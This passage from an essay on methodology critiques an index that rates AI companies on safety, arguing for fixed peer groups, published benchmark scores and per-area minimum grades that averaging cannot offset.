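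The organisation should also fix the peer group before grading anyone. The institute chose its nine companies using a leaderboard from 11 April 2026, evidence of continued investment, and a rule that North America, Europe and Asia must each have at least one company. It kept DeepSeek for another edition even though DeepSeek had no model in the top ten. These choices are defensible, but each one changes the average. Whenever the list changes, the organisation should publish best-in-class scores for both the old and new lists. It should do the same when its questions change, as the institute's did this time when it added indicators on military use and major safety incidents.

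Finally, a rating needs a minimum that neither a high rank nor good grades elsewhere can offset. The institute averages grades across six areas, so Anthropic's B+ for sharing information makes up for its D+ in existential safety. If a company needed at least a C− in every area to pass, Anthropic would still rank first, but all nine companies would fail.

Companies could fairly complain that setting a minimum nobody meets follows Demsetz's nirvana approach. The organisation can answer this complaint by choosing requirements that a real lab could meet now, such as publishing a safety framework or letting outsiders test a model before release. It can then add harder requirements on dates announced in advance.

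A rater must not lower the minimum because companies have got worse. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened their pledges to pause. If they had all done so equally, a ranking of the four would not have changed, but all four would now fail a minimum that required the original pledge.
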